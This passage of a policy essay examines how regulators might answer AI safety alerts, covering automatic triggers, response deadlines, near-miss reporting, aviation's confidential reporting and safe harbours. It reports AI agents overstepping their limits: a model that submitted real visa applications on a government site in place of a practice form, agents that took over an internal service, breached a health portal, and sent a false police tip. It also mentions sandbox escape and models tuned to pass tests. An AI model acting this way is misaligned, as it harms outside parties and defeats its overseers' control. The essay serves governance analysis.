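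Cooperation is a poor measure of danger, though, because a helpful developer may have a dangerous model and an obstructive one may only be protecting trade secrets. If developers of dangerous models refused to answer questions twice as often as others, a refusal would raise the probability in the example from 14 to about 25 percent, which is still too low for a recall. The refusal would justify a fine. A regulator with good evidence of an imminent disaster, however, should not start with letters and escalate gradually. Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* describes starting with mild measures as a presumption, which leaves room for such exceptions.

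### Discretion, automatic triggers and deadlines

The European Commission may decline to act on even a strong qualified alert. Legislators who wanted less discretion could write automatic triggers, so that a particular result always leads to a particular measure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, comes close to this. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards, similar to the levels used for biological laboratories. Developers would know in advance what they would have to do after a given result, and officials under political pressure would find it harder to exempt a model.

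Automatic triggers are much less suitable for expensive measures. If one positive result in the worked example always led to a recall, 86 percent of the recalled models would be safe. Developers could also tune their models to score just below the trigger, and a fixed test can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's hacking puzzles did. The US proposal avoids some of these problems by attaching safeguards, rather than recalls, to its levels.

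Under a duty to respond, the regulator must answer each alert by a deadline but can choose the answer. The consequence of missing the deadline matters as much as its length. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US testing centre, must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them if CAISI does not finish in time. An understaffed CAISI would have little influence under this rule. If developers instead had to wait for the evaluation, an understaffed agency could block every release by being slow.

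Preserving logs and answering a standard list of questions take little effort, so it probably makes sense for an alert that meets a basic standard to trigger them automatically. Restrictions and recalls need judgement. In both cases the regulator could be required to send whoever raised the alert a short written answer, and it could publish a version without trade secrets or instructions for attackers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries on a related criterion, namely whether authorities have published records of how they received, handled or reported specific AI incidents.

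### Near misses

The weakest part of the calculation is that nobody knows how often models are dangerous or how often alarms are false. Disasters are too rare to provide those figures, but near-miss reports would help. Near misses are more common, and a collection of them can show which safeguards keep failing and which frightening events rarely lead to harm, as Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

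Hoefer's main example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. But the same fault in a test of banking software might have moved real money.

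In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined terms for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. A control incident consists of significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not the actions affect anyone outside. A near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Escaping a sandbox is therefore a control incident even if the agent does no damage. If the agent finds a way out but is caught before using it, that is a near miss.

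This threshold is much better than the one in SB 53. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service would clearly have met it. Under the guidance, developers should also verify and strengthen containment before they restart their agents, which OpenAI did only partly in July. But all ten practices in the guidance are voluntary, including notifying the government.

### When disclosure leads to punishment

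Hoefer also points out that the most useful reports are the riskiest for a company to write. A candid report records which safeguards failed, what engineers knew and when, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Other developers will have noticed that the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own statements about the breach.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an incident will cost a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business if it becomes public, and that it has a 25 percent chance of becoming public if the company stays silent. Silence then costs $1.25 million on average, plus a quarter of any penalty for failing to report, while reporting costs the full $5 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent unless the penalty exceeded $15 million, and SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If confidentiality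 and leniency reduced the cost of reporting to $1 million, the company would do better to report even without a penalty.

Companies have been slow to report incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report another incident, involving RubyGems, to the AI Office, and suggest that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason.

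### What aviation did about it

Denmark offers the most relevant evidence because it disclosed aviation safety reports before making them confidential. In 1997, freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the reports' contents. A year later, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001, parliament voted unanimously to make reporting mandatory, ban officials from disclosing reports, and bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it.

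Reports of flight safety events then rose by more than 75 percent, Denmark said in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Air traffic staff began reporting many events that the authority had not heard about before. Many reports described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway by mistake, and the authority and the service providers acted on them.

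The reform combined a duty to report, secrecy and protection from prosecution, so the figures cannot show which mattered most. If the 75 percent increase is measured from the low after 1997, it would not have restored reporting to the 1996 level. Nor does an increase in reports prove that flying became safer. Still, the fall after 1997 is fairly strong evidence that publicity discourages reporting. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has warned that unwarranted prosecution also discourages it and leads to a "don't get caught" culture (Moxon, writing for FlightGlobal). In the United States, air traffic controllers filed far more safety reports after a new voluntary programme began, according to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012).

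*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for reports under the AI Act. It cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment.

However, Denmark's protection was for individuals, such as pilots and controllers, and covered only events that had not become accidents or formal incidents. It would not have given an airline immunity for a crash. The incentives also differ, because pilots share an interest in avoiding crashes, while an AI developer may gain from hiding a problem that its competitors have to deal with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that reporting will work better where the people who report share such an interest, or where the law adds incentives such as a safe harbour, which protects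 those who meet certain conditions from liability.

A fair reporting system for AI would give the strongest protection to prompt reports of near misses and to the employees who write them. The regulator could not fine a company on the basis of such a report, but it could still order the company to fix the problem and use evidence it found elsewhere. If a company attacked somebody else's systems, reporting promptly would reduce its penalty but not give it immunity, and the victims could still sue. The penalty for failing to report would be much higher than it is in California today.

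Existing protections in California and the EU offer developers limited reassurance. Cal OES can still pass confidential incident reports to other state agencies, and the facts in a report to the European Commission can lead to an investigation.

Reporting deadlines that run from discovery create another incentive problem, because they give developers with poor monitoring more time. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the company did not detect this until late September, so such a deadline would have started only then. Leniency should depend on whether a company was monitoring its agents properly as well as on how fast it reported.

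### Proposals for frontier AI and the objections to them

GovAI recommended in September 2026 that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and pilots of safe harbours. Starting with pilots is sensible because nobody has tested whether safe harbours would make companies in this industry more candid.

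Other proposals would put developers' money at risk. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the AI companies, which would enforce standards and have the companies review one another's incidents. Competitors would understand the technical details better than most officials, but they might go easy on each other, so a regulator would still need to see the reviews.

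None of this helps much with downloaded models, since their developers may never hear of an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting partly for this reason. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The victims of such a worm would need somewhere to report it.

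A common objection to low thresholds is that they would produce more reports than regulators can handle. Denmark, with around 1,700 registered aircraft, received 3,617 aviation reports in 2002, about ten a day. Most reports in a healthy system concern minor events, according to *Reporting culture*, a page by Finland's transport agency, Traficom. There are far fewer frontier developers than aircraft, but one developer can run thousands of agents at once, and several hundred of them may make the same mistake. Regulators could accept monthly summaries of routine near misses and require immediate reports only when an agent is still out of control or has reached someone else's systems.

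False alarms are a more serious objection when they lead to orders. In the worked example, 98 of the 226 models that the regulator would recall, or 43 percent, are safe even after two independent positive results. The recalls are worth making on average, but they also take safe models off the market. Developers should therefore be able to see the evidence, challenge how the regulator estimated the danger and get a quick decision from someone who did not make the original order.

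Holding a hearing before issuing an order would be fairer to the developer, but a dangerous model could cause harm in the meantime. A regulator for frontier models could instead issue temporary orders, like Italy's urgent restriction of ChatGPT in 2023. One alarming result could justify an order if the harm might be irreversible, and the order would expire automatically unless the regulator found independent evidence of the risk by a deadline.
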